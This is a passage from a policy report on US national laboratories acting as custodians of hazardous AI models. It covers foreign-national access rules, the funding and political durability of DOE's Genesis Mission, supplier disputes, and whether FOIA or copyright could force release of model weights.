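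The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*, exempts US citizens, green-card holders and international nuclear inspectors. The bar covers only areas that directly support NNSA's mission, so a laboratory may be able to divide up a building like the National Ignition Facility, where weapons scientists and academic physicists use the same lasers. The energy secretary can also waive the bar for one person at a time, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days ahead that the visit serves national security, that the visitor will see no classified data, that other agencies have helped to reduce the risks, and that a background check found no hidden military or intelligence ties.

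The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the existing bar to another part of the code, and kept DOE's existing orders in force and the exemption for inspectors from the four countries. The Washington Times (2025) was wrong to present the bar as new and to report that it would also restrict those inspectors. One new requirement is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, which directs DOE to have all its personnel report trips to certain countries, including holidays, before they leave.

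Congress has tried something like this before. A law passed after the espionage scare of the 1990s kept citizens of China, Russia, Iran and other "sensitive" countries out of the same three laboratories for 11 months from November 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000).

### Order 142.3C

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (DOE Order 142.3C), approved on March 31, 2026, sets the rules for everyone else. It covers anyone without US citizenship or nationality who wants to enter a DOE site or use the department's information or technology, including remotely. The order defines technology to include scientific software, so a foreigner who wants to query a laboratory's model from home needs approval, much as a visitor would.

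Outside the weapons sites, the order's strictest rules apply to nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. The energy secretary, the deputy secretary or an under secretary must approve their first request, unless they have a green card. The next strictest rules apply to nationals of a "country of risk", a separate DOE list that has long included China. The order defines a national as anyone who was born in the country, is a citizen of it, or works for or represents an organization based there. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore counts as a Chinese national, although the bar at the weapons laboratories would not apply to her unless she was acting for one of the four countries. US citizens are exempt from the order, even if they hold a second passport, but green card holders are not.

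A national of a country of risk has to complete a questionnaire covering ten years of jobs, all their education, every published paper with its coauthors, every patent, and the journals for which they have reviewed papers. It also covers money from the foreign government in the past seven years, any military or intelligence service, and close relatives who work for that government. DOE then asks other federal agencies whether they hold information on the applicant, a procedure it calls an indices check. For these applicants, the check must be complete before access begins, and DOE recommends applying at least 45 days ahead. Congress has said that checks for the weapons laboratories should take no more than 15 days.

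A US citizen must make the decision. Approval lasts up to two years for people from countries on DOE's sensitive list and for anyone working on a sensitive subject, and up to four years in most other cases. It can never outlast the person's immigration status.

DOE's Science and Technology Risk Matrix lists technologies that the department wants to protect but that no export control or secrecy rule covers. Nationals of countries of risk need additional approval to access restricted items on the list. DOE's local office must first agree to consider the request. Someone must then explain in writing how the access would benefit the United States. DOE's intelligence office carries out deeper vetting, and an under secretary in Washington makes the final decision.

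People who do research under a user agreement at a user facility outside NNSA are exempt from the matrix review but must still meet all the other requirements.

### One postdoc, two laboratories

Suppose a Chinese citizen with a postdoctoral job at a university in Chicago wants to ask a model held by Argonne about battery materials. Argonne belongs to the Office of Science, so the weapons-laboratory bar doesn't apply. She fills in the questionnaire and waits, probably at least six weeks, for the background check. Argonne must also consider export controls. An official can then approve her for up to two years.

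Whether she needs the matrix review depends on whether she is using a user facility, a term the order never defines. Access to the same model could therefore range from easy to nearly impossible, depending on which web address she uses. Argonne's supercomputing center is an established user facility, so a model it runs for people who have signed its user agreement would probably qualify. The American Science Cloud's gateway is harder to classify because it is a service shared among laboratories and gives access to projects rather than time on an instrument. If the gateway isn't a user facility, and DOE treats either her topic or the model itself as restricted, her question about batteries has to go to an under secretary.

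Now suppose Los Alamos holds the model. If it runs on a classified machine like Venado, she can't use it, since clearances normally go only to US citizens. If it runs on an unclassified machine, as Vision is supposed to be, it is less clear whether she can. The statute forbids DOE to admit her to certain areas, and she wouldn't be entering them by using the model from Chicago. But Order 142.3C prohibits "access" to any facility of a weapons laboratory, and it defines an access request to include remote use of DOE technology. A cautious laboratory would read the order broadly and refuse. The secretary could grant a waiver, but would have to certify to Congress that a question about batteries serves national security, which seems unlikely.

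| | Argonne, as a user facility | Argonne, not as a user facility | Los Alamos, unclassified machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she barred as a Chinese citizen? | No | No | Yes in person, probably for remote queries too |
| Questionnaire and background check first? | Yes | Yes | Yes, even with a waiver |
| Matrix review? | No | If the technology is restricted | If the technology is restricted |
| Who decides? | DOE's local office or the laboratory | The same, or an under secretary if restricted | The secretary or the head of NNSA must grant a waiver first |

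The exemption for user facilities makes sense for an X-ray machine because staff can see what sample a visitor has brought, and the machine can't do much besides study samples. A general model can answer questions in every field on the matrix, so exempting it could remove the review for all those fields. Even with the review, the laboratory would need to filter an approved postdoc's questions.

The order restricts open models less, because it exempts information that is already public and not on a sensitive subject. That exemption should cover most weights that anyone can download, but it less clearly covers running such a model on Argonne's computers.

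### How many people are affected

*US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that more than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens received access to the national laboratories in fiscal 2023, about one in five of the roughly 40,000 foreign users.

The figures for fiscal 2025 cover only China. They are DOE's figures, as reported in a June letter from Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee to the energy secretary (U.S. Senate, 2026).

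| Type of access by Chinese nationals, fiscal 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Employment at a laboratory | 2,100 |
| Uses of user facilities, in person or remote | More than 5,000 |

The senators conclude that DOE has not substantially reduced the exposure. The numbers are not enough to tell whether they are right, because the 2023 total includes Russians and the last row of the table counts uses rather than people. One student who logs in for three projects might be counted three times.

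The 2,100 employees matter most for custody because an employee might maintain the computer that holds the weights, while a remote user sees only answers. The laboratories have a little over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, so if most of the 2,100 do technical work, they are about one in 20 of the technical staff. Order 142.3C already limits what some of them may do. Without a waiver, for instance, a Chinese national can't directly supervise a colleague with a security clearance.

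### The GATE Act

Cotton and Lee want a much broader ban. The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, or GATE Act, would extend the bar to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. It would exempt US citizens and green-card holders. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit National Laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals*, the ban would start on the day the bill became law and would end existing access. DOE and the intelligence agencies could grant waivers.

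The bill would very likely stop the postdoc from querying a model at Argonne as well as at Los Alamos, because it covers access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology".

The bill has made little progress. Cotton introduced it in March 2025, and by June 2026 he and Lee were complaining that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it, according to Capitol Releases. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version in August 2026. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no cosponsors for it, and LegiScan's *GATE Act of 2026* (2026) showed it pending in the House science committee. Both versions will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

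### What the limits protect

In the late 1990s, according to The Washington Times, intelligence officials disclosed that Chinese agents had obtained secrets about at least seven advanced US warheads. A 1998 intelligence report described DOE as "under attack by foreign collectors".

China also recruits scientists openly. Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, reported in *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) that at least 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021 later returned to China to support research programs, including military ones. Returning is legal, and most of what these scientists took with them was probably ordinary expertise. But expertise is a large part of what a laboratory running a frontier model would have to protect. Someone who spent two years learning how to train such a model could help build another without copying any files.

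Supporters of tighter limits also cite Chinese law. Cotton and Lee write that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with its intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw DOE's science programs in the first Trump administration, made a similar argument to Congress. According to MeriTalk, he also thinks DOE's orders give officials and laboratory employees too much discretion.

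China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, though lawyers disagree about how far that duty applies abroad. The law's wording probably matters less than the pressure the Chinese government can put on someone's parents. That pressure is a good reason for the questionnaire to ask about relatives, but a weaker reason for rules based on citizenship, because a naturalized American may have parents in China and a Chinese dissident may have no family left there.

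The laboratories' history also weakens the case for relying on citizenship. The insiders who took or exposed classified data at Los Alamos and Sandia were authorized to handle it, which foreigners almost never are. The bar on the four countries would not have stopped any of these insiders. It is more useful against someone who collects unclassified work, meets the staff and looks for people to recruit, but outsiders have no good count of how often that happens. Even the senators' letter gives no number of spies caught at the laboratories.

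### What the limits cost

The United States depends heavily on foreigners in the fields a custodian would need. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites figures showing that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Many of these people are now citizens or have green cards, so the figures overstate how many a ban would exclude. In physics, foreign citizens have earned more than 40% of American doctorates in recent years.

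The best evidence on how scientists react to a crackdown comes from two that began in 2018. The Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against university scientists for failing to disclose ties to China. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the program in 2022. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also began investigating grant holders over similar ties.

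*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The answers may exaggerate the effect, because frightened people had more reason to respond and many who think about leaving never go. But the paper also traced scientists' affiliations through millions of publications and found that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists were moving from the United States to China.

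*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, especially when influential papers counted for more. The comparison is sensible because both groups worked internationally, but the pandemic complicates it because it may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

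Neither study examined the national laboratories, and investigating people is different from refusing them entry. But both suggest that a crackdown affects many more scientists than the few it is aimed at. A strict ban would probably deter some Chinese-American citizens, even though they are legally exempt from it.

Exclusion can also backfire. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that a researcher the government turns down on security grounds still has the idea, and now has a reason to look for support elsewhere, possibly from a rival government. When Congress was debating the weapons-laboratory bar, the Biden administration objected more narrowly that the bar would "severely limit" its contact with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In response, Congress exempted some exchanges of this kind.

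The Trump administration has taken conflicting positions on foreign talent. In its August 2026 science strategy, it promised to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026). A year earlier, in its National Security Strategy, the administration had described global talent as a threat to American workers.

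### When the government tried it on a company

Just Security reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreigner access to its models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

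A national laboratory would have coped better, because it already records the citizenship of its foreign users and could have kept the model running for Americans. That is an advantage of laboratory custody, but it also makes exclusion easier. A laboratory could cut off its model's Chinese users without inconveniencing anyone else, so few people would object.

The legal basis for the restriction also applies to laboratories. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in Chicago counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Just Security argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology, depending on what it contains. The postdoc could therefore pass every check in Order 142.3C and still receive an answer that Argonne needed a license to give her, and nobody would know this until the model had produced the answer.

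### Vetting by what a person can reach

Just Security proposes that AI companies match the vetting to the damage a person could do. Most foreign employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government blacklists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also be asked about their travel, foreign contacts and business ties. The few who could move the model weights or switch off safeguards would undergo an investigation close to the one for a security clearance. The company would log everyone's queries and the model's outputs.

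This approach fits a laboratory well. Regardless of nationality, the postdoc would get a quick check before using a filtered remote service, and an engineer with access to the weights would get a very thorough one.

Suppose five of 5,000 Chinese researchers work for Chinese intelligence (these numbers are invented). A ban stops all five and excludes 4,995 others. Vetting that catches three of the five and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest excludes about 100 innocent people and lets two spies through. If those two can reach the model's weights, the ban is probably justified, because a theft can't be undone. If they can only ask questions that the laboratory filters and records, the ban excludes too many people for the protection it adds.

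Contact vetting could exclude nearly as many Chinese scientists as a ban if reviewers applied the proposed rules literally. Just Security takes its questions about foreign contacts from the rules for arms exporters, which treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens as warning signs. A Chinese postdoc who flies home every winter and phones her mother would show both. A trained spy might also have a cleaner record than an honest researcher. Some work would stay closed to Chinese nationals regardless of vetting, because the government's policy is to deny them licenses for military technology. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep them out of tests designed to draw out weapons information.

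Vetting also requires staff. In *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, Sternstein (2026) reports that the Pentagon is turning to AI to check the professors it funds, after a watchdog criticized it for having too few staff to do so. Experts warned that the AI misunderstands research partnerships and could miss real espionage unless people make the final decision. DOE would face the same staff shortage if thousands of foreign scientists applied to use a model.

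Order 142.3C already lets an under secretary approve whole categories of requests that would otherwise need the matrix review one at a time. DOE could use it to approve filtered, logged queries on ordinary scientific subjects, and its intelligence office could then spend its time on the people who work near the weights.

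## Would the arrangement outlast a president or a budget?

The under secretary who can approve whole categories of foreign scientists is a political appointee, and a successor could withdraw the approvals just as easily. The next president takes office in January 2029, and Congress can change the budget every year. A custodian would have to guard dangerous model weights reliably through changes of president and budget.

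### What holds a program up

| Support | How it can end | Does the Genesis Mission have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The next president can revoke it with a signature | Yes |
| Yearly appropriation | Congress can cut it or fail to pass it on time | Only through DOE's existing programs |
| One-time money from Congress | It runs out | Yes, $265 million from a 2025 law |
| Statute | Congress has to repeal or replace it | No |
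| Laboratory contracts | They expire, or DOE chooses another contractor | Yes, though they cover the laboratories' work in general |
| Hardware | It wears out, or nobody pays for electricity and staff | Yes, including machines shared with companies |

An executive order is the quickest of these to put in place and the easiest to undo. Trump's order also provided no funding, as McKenzie (2025) pointed out in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* the day after the signing.

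A statute is much harder to undo, but even a program with a statute and a budget can suffer if an administration doesn't want to spend the money. According to MeriTalk, Democrat Deborah Ross complained at a House hearing in December 2025 that the administration was terminating or freezing billions of dollars of existing energy and research projects while promising to double the country's scientific productivity.

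Gil, the mission's director, seems to agree that the order is not enough. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said the mission needs more research money and a bipartisan law making the program permanent if it is to survive a change in politics. He was discussing such a law with members of both houses in June. That month DOE also signed a $1 billion partnership with Japan to share information, which gives Japan's government some interest in keeping the program going.

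### Where the money has come from

The one-time money came from the budget law that Trump signed in July 2025. It gave DOE $150 million for civilian work, mainly to clean up scientific data so that AI models can learn from it. NNSA got $115 million, which the Congressional Research Service says remains available through fiscal 2029, so a little of it could in principle outlast Trump's presidency. NNSA was also due more than $28 million from a government fund for modernizing technology.

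DOE announced $320 million in awards in December 2025, including $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for the models consortium. It then offered $294 million to research teams. Even if all $265 million from the 2025 law went toward both, DOE would have to find at least $349 million elsewhere. IFP reports that most of the money comes from DOE's regular budget, through either the Office of Science or funds that the laboratories set aside for research they choose themselves.

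Other agencies have made promises too. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission, but agencies can spend only what Congress gives them. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, the president's science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the mission should be part of federal research, not a substitute for the other agencies' work.

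### The $1.2 billion that Congress turned down

In April 2026 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run the Genesis Mission. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the office would help buy several AI supercomputers for Argonne and Oak Ridge, improve the sites, and pay to operate the new machines. The office had received no appropriation of its own in 2025 or 2026.

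The administration wanted to take the whole sum from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law. That would have avoided a fight over new spending, but the money could be used only once. A supercomputer needs electricity and staff every year, so DOE would have had to ask Congress for operating money in 2028 or take it from another program.

The House Appropriations Committee left the new office out. It recommended $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, $125 million more than in 2026, with increases for supercomputing, quantum computing and AI (House Appropriations Committee). *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the committee also supported the Genesis Mission but asked for more detail about its costs and the infrastructure it needs. Neither request suggests hostility to the program.

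The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on November 12. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion request for the new office and that the Senate draft would cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. The cap is 39% of the request for the new office alone. It is also less than the combined $614 million for DOE's December awards and its research competition, though DOE may spread those awards over several years.

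The Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Vergano (2026) reported in *Science Policy Faces a Post-Election Shake-Up in Congress* that the outgoing Congress would have to decide on spending. It has until midnight on December 11, when the current stopgap expires. It could pass another stopgap and leave the decision to its successor. Stopgaps usually continue existing programs at the previous year's level and rarely let agencies start new ones, so the new office would probably have to keep waiting for its own money.

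The Democrats' gains may not hurt the program much. Ross was enthusiastic about the mission but objected to the accompanying cuts to other research. A Democratic Congress might well fund AI at the laboratories while refusing to let the White House pay for it with those cuts.

Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is a "decade-long endeavor" and that it cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. Meanwhile, he is relying on the mission's partners, who have committed $2.5 billion. That is more than five times the Senate's cap, though much of it isn't cash. If Congress provides less, DOE will depend more on the companies whose models a custodian might have to guard.

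### Is the mission taking money from other research?

In a November 2026 interview with FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as diversion. Some of the first awards went to projects from 2024, as Zhang had reported, and relabeling an AI project that DOE would have funded anyway takes nothing from anyone else.

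The Office of Science's budget barely changed from 2025 to 2026, so if the office starts new AI projects, it has to end or shrink other work. That may be sensible, and research agencies make such choices every year, but a biologist whose grant DOE does not renew could reasonably call it a diversion of funds.

The clearest evidence for the charge is the administration's 2027 budget request, which would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, almost as much as the administration sought for the new AI office. The two sums are budgeted separately, so DOE would not be moving money directly from one to the other. But the biological and environmental program would lose 54% of its budget, including $124 million for genomic science. In its justification for that program, DOE says the request "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission".

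Congress has resisted so far. It rejected a similar cut to the biological program for 2026, and for 2027 the House committee recommended $800 million, about twice the administration's request and 6% less than the year before. The charge therefore fairly describes what the administration has asked for. It is less certain that it describes what DOE has already done, because confirming that would take figures for how much each program has lost to Genesis projects since November 2025. The detailed costs that the House committee wants could help settle the question, and the Senate's cap would limit how much DOE could shift in future.

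### Why earlier programs lived or died

Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, although it had far more money and construction behind it than the Genesis Mission has now. President Reagan had approved it in 1987 as the world's most powerful particle accelerator, and DOE had already spent about $2 billion and bored nearly 15 miles of a 54-mile tunnel in Texas. But the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, foreign governments had not contributed as much as DOE hoped, and Congress wanted to reduce the deficit. About half the states had competed to host the collider, and many lost interest once Texas won. President Clinton supported it, but the House voted against it by about two to one.

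Hardware protects a program only if the hardware is useful before the program is finished. Physicists could not use part of a tunnel, but another program can take over a working supercomputer the same week.

The Exascale Computing Project did much better. DOE ran it from 2016 to 2024, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, to prepare software and technology for computers that perform a quintillion calculations a second. It cost about $1.8 billion, not counting the machines. Like the Genesis Mission, it grew out of an executive order, which Obama signed in 2015. Aurora, one of the planned machines, arrived years late, which might have ended a project with fewer supporters.

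The exascale project's most important advantage was that the Office of Science and NNSA both needed the computers and ran the project together. A member of Congress who cared about warheads and one who cared about climate models could both vote for it. The work was also spread among laboratories in several states, it had a clear technical goal, and both parties worried that China would get there first. The connection with weapons, which critics of militarization object to, was probably one of the main reasons the project lasted. A civilian custodian with no weapons work would give up some of its best protection in Congress.

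In 2024, DOE announced its previous AI plan, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The plan depended on a large new program that Congress never approved, and IFP writes that FASST never got beyond planning. The name disappeared after Biden left office, but DOE had already begun some of the projects that became part of the Genesis Mission. Both plans center on better data, bigger computers, scientific models and ways to apply them. But safe and trustworthy AI was one of FASST's four main themes, while the Genesis order is mostly about speeding up research.

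Something similar happened to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in late 2023 to test advanced models. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and the institute's director left a few weeks later. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests companies' models but puts more weight on national security, competition with foreign AI and helping American industry. The institute had no statute of its own and only a small budget, so it probably survived because officials in the new administration also found its tests useful.

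The Genesis Mission looks more like the exascale project than the collider. It spreads work across all 17 laboratories and hundreds of other institutions, and it serves both science and weapons. But its purpose is less clear. IFP notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis then had 26, and recommends choosing fewer so that Congress can judge the results. That is good advice, but it has a political drawback, as IFP acknowledges. Senators may stop supporting the program if it drops the challenges that bring money to their states, much as they did with the collider when Texas won it.

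Judging by this record, the next president will probably keep most of the AI work at the laboratories, perhaps under another name. Computers and projects seem to survive a change of president more easily than safety policies do, and a custodian depends on those policies.

### What happens to the weights

Suppose Argonne holds the only copy of a hazardous chemistry model in January 2029, and the new president revokes the Genesis order and requests no money for the model. The chemist with 500 candidate drugs loses access halfway through her work. The engineers who maintain the filters move to other projects. The weights remain on Argonne's drives and in its backups, and they are still just as dangerous.

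Guarding a stored model costs much less than running it, because the laboratory can erase the copy on its supercomputer and lock the remaining one in a vault. The greater risk is that nobody is assigned to do this. The staff who know where the backups are may leave before anyone makes a complete list. Even with a full staff, Los Alamos once spent months looking for two disks that had never existed.

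The nuclear industry has a partial solution. US rules require the owners of power reactors to set money aside for dismantling them, so that a bankrupt company doesn't leave behind a radioactive site with no money to dismantle it. A custodian could keep a similar reserve, enough to guard each model for several years or to destroy every copy and verify the destruction.

NNSA's staffing changed quickly twice in 2025. In February, during mass firings across the government, DOE dismissed some of NNSA's employees. Press estimates ran as high as 350, while the department said fewer than 50. NNSA reversed nearly all the dismissals within days but had trouble reaching some people because they had already lost their work email. In October, during a government shutdown, NNSA sent about 1,400 federal employees home without pay.

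The laboratories' contractors kept working through the shutdown with money left over from earlier budgets. This is a strength of the system described at the start, since most of the people who would run the model don't work directly for the government. But federal officials approve waivers, inspect security and decide disputed cases, and during a long shutdown there might be too few of them to supervise the contractors still running the model.

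Access rules can change even without a budget crisis. At the December 2025 hearing, Gil promised that DOE would not export models containing classified information to private companies, and that it would treat models as carefully as the data used to train them. The mission would also use many specialized models instead of one general system, partly to keep sensitive data from spreading. Secrecy law would already require much of this for classified data. But for a hazardous model trained only on public papers, the promise is department policy, which a later secretary could change without asking Congress.

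A new secretary could do much more harm by publishing the model weights than by making access too strict. Scientists would lose time under overly strict rules, but the next secretary could relax them. If the weights were published, no later administration could take them back, and DOE would likewise lose control of any copies given to a favored company or ally.

Suppose each new administration had a 10% chance of making such a mistake (an invented figure). Over three changes of administration, or 12 years, the risk would be about 27%. An annual theft risk of 1%, the figure invented earlier for a laboratory, would add up to only about 11% over that period. Few models will stay dangerous that long, because other developers will catch up. But an institution that receives a new dangerous model every year will always hold a dangerous one when the president changes.

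It would therefore make sense to let officials tighten access immediately but make them wait before loosening it. Congress could require 90 days' notice and an outside board's approval before DOE released any weights or moved a model to a less protected tier. Trump has dismissed members of several independent agencies before their terms ended, so a determined president might replace the board first. Even then, the delay would at least give Congress and the public time to object.

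### When a supplier falls out of favor

A laboratory that hosts a company's model also depends on that company's standing with the government. In the dispute that led to Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept such limits. The order also covered scientists who used Claude to write code for fusion research, though they had no part in the dispute.

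The laboratories do not seem to have stopped using Claude immediately, since DOE's gateway still listed it in July. Shortly before DOE announced its July awards, IFP still counted Anthropic among the organizations with Genesis agreements, but this is weak evidence of continuing work because Anthropic had signed before the dispute began. It is unclear whether the gateway kept Claude after the six-month deadline in late August, or whether Livermore's staff still had access to it.

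For scientists who only send questions through the gateway, losing a supplier is inconvenient but manageable. DOE can point the same address at another company's model, and users can adjust their software and repeat any tests that depended on Claude. This is a good reason for a laboratory to offer models from several companies.

Losing a supplier would be harder for a laboratory that held the supplier's weights. If Livermore had been hosting an unreleased Anthropic model in February, the president's order would have required the laboratory to stop using it, but someone would still have had to guard it. Anthropic's engineers, who would understand the model's weaknesses best, might have lost access to the site while the laboratory decided whether to store, return or destroy the weights.

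The dispute could also make companies less willing to hand over dangerous models. A company might agree to laboratory custody only if the government promised not to use the model for certain purposes. After February, it would have to consider that it could lose all its federal business by insisting on such limits. The September ruling that upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk makes that threat more credible.

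Both sides can still cooperate when they need to. Anthropic consulted the government about its cryptographic discoveries while still fighting the designation. But a laboratory should not have to improvise during a political dispute, so its agreement with the company should settle in advance who guards the weights if the laboratory can no longer run them, who pays, and which of the company's engineers may stay until the last copy is safe.

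## Could the public demand a copy of the model?

A custodian could also lose control of the weights through a public records request. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. Federal employees' work has no copyright in the United States. If both rules applied to a laboratory's model, a requester could get the weights for little more than the cost of copying them and then legally post them online.

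Copyright law determines whether people who already have the weights may copy them, while FOIA determines whether the government has to supply them. A model could therefore be free of copyright and still be withheld for decades. Both questions depend largely on who trained the model, and no court appears to have ruled on either one for AI weights.

### Who owns a model that taxpayers paid for?

Section 105 of the copyright law denies protection to "any work of the United States Government", meaning anything a federal officer or employee prepares as part of the job. The government can still hold copyrights that others transfer to it. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress has amended the section several times since 2019, beginning with an exception for civilian teachers at military colleges.

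Scientists at 16 of the 17 laboratories work for contractors, so section 105 doesn't cover what they write. When Congress wrote the law, it considered extending the ban on copyright to contractors. According to a House report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (2010), the argument for doing so was that taxpayers who have paid for a work shouldn't have to pay again to use it, and the argument against was that some important works might never be produced or published without copyright. Congress left the decision to each agency.

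In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), a lawsuit over laboratory software, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described DOE's contracts with the company that ran Sandia. The government owned nearly all the records the company produced and controlled the rights to its inventions and software. But the company could ask to keep those rights if it planned to sell or license the work. If DOE agreed, the government kept a license to use the work for its own purposes.

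Those contracts date from the early 1990s, but the copyright notices on many later laboratory programs have similar terms. A common version lets the government copy and modify the program for its own use. After five years, a period DOE can extend, the government may also distribute the program to the public. A contractor's copyright may therefore delay publication but not prevent it permanently.

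### Can anyone copyright weights?

Copyright protects original expression by a human author, and hard work alone is not enough. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court denied copyright to an alphabetical telephone directory because the company had made no creative choices in compiling it. In 2025, a federal appeals court held that a picture generated entirely by a machine had no copyright.

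Weights look vulnerable on both grounds. Engineers write the training code, but they don't choose the value of any particular weight. The best argument for protecting weights is that courts protect compiled software, the ones and zeros that a machine produces from a programmer's code. But weights are not a translation of the training code in the way that compiled software is a translation of the programmer's code. A court might still find enough creativity in the engineers' choice of data and design to protect the weights. Copyright in the weights is therefore doubtful, while copyright in the code that trains and runs the model is fairly secure.

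Copyright gives a custodian one way to respond to a leak. After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, the company sent a copyright notice asking a website to remove a tool for downloading them. DOE couldn't do that in the United States for a model that its own employees had trained. This would make little difference, though, because takedown notices rarely stop people who are determined to share a file.

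### Is a model a "record"?

FOIA covers only "agency records", so a requester first has to show that weights are records. Since 1996 the act has defined the term to include information an agency keeps in any format, including electronic ones. The Department of Justice noted at the time that the definition didn't mention software but seemed to cover electronic information broadly.

Courts have nevertheless treated software case by case, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the act. In a 1993 case, a court ruled that a program was a record because its authors had built it for the data in one government study, so the program's design helped explain the study. The Sandia program in *Gilmore*, CLERVER, let people in different places work on the same technical drawings by video conference. It contained no government data, and the court held that it was not an agency record.

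DOE faced the question again when a company requested a Livermore program that detected intruders on computer networks, and the department's local office refused. In *Case No. VFA-0254* (1997), DOE's appeals office sent the request back because the local office had never considered whether the program was a record. The appeals office distinguished software that preserves or works on particular information from software that only connects people to each other.

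By that standard, weights are probably records, because they can retain some of their training data. A model trained on forty years of reactor measurements is closer to the program in the 1993 case than to a video-conferencing tool.

The best precedent for the opposite view is the Ninth Circuit's *SDC Development Corporation v. Mathews* (1976). The National Library of Medicine had spent $10 million on computer tapes with citations and abstracts of two million medical articles, and it charged $50,000 a year for them. A company sent $500 for copying and demanded the tapes under FOIA. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion against the company. Congress had passed FOIA mainly so that people could see how agencies were organized and made decisions, and the tapes showed neither.

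DOE could make the same argument about a chemistry model, since the weights would reveal very little about how the department works. But the Ninth Circuit also relied on a separate law that let the library charge for its tapes, and on the fact that the library was already selling the information to anyone who wanted it, so there was no danger of official secrecy. Neither would apply to DOE's model, and a custodian of a hazardous model would be keeping it secret on purpose. The ruling also predates the 1996 definition.

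### Whose record is it?

The Supreme Court set out the main test for an agency record in 1989. The agency must have created or obtained the record, and it must control the record when the request arrives. The department's lawyers explain in the Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor* that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considers four things when it assesses control:

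1. Whether the record's creator intended to keep control of it.
2. Whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely.
3. How far the agency's staff have read it or relied on it.
4. How fully the agency has made it part of its own files.

The government's right to obtain a record does not by itself make it an agency record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), critics of a study of diabetes treatments, funded by federal grants, wanted its raw data. The government could have demanded the data under the terms of the grants, but it never had. As the Society of American Archivists summarizes the case, the Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records, even though officials had relied on a report based on them. A university that trains a model with a DOE grant and keeps the weights on its own computers would be in much the same position. Some of the Genesis Mission's university teams may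 be too.

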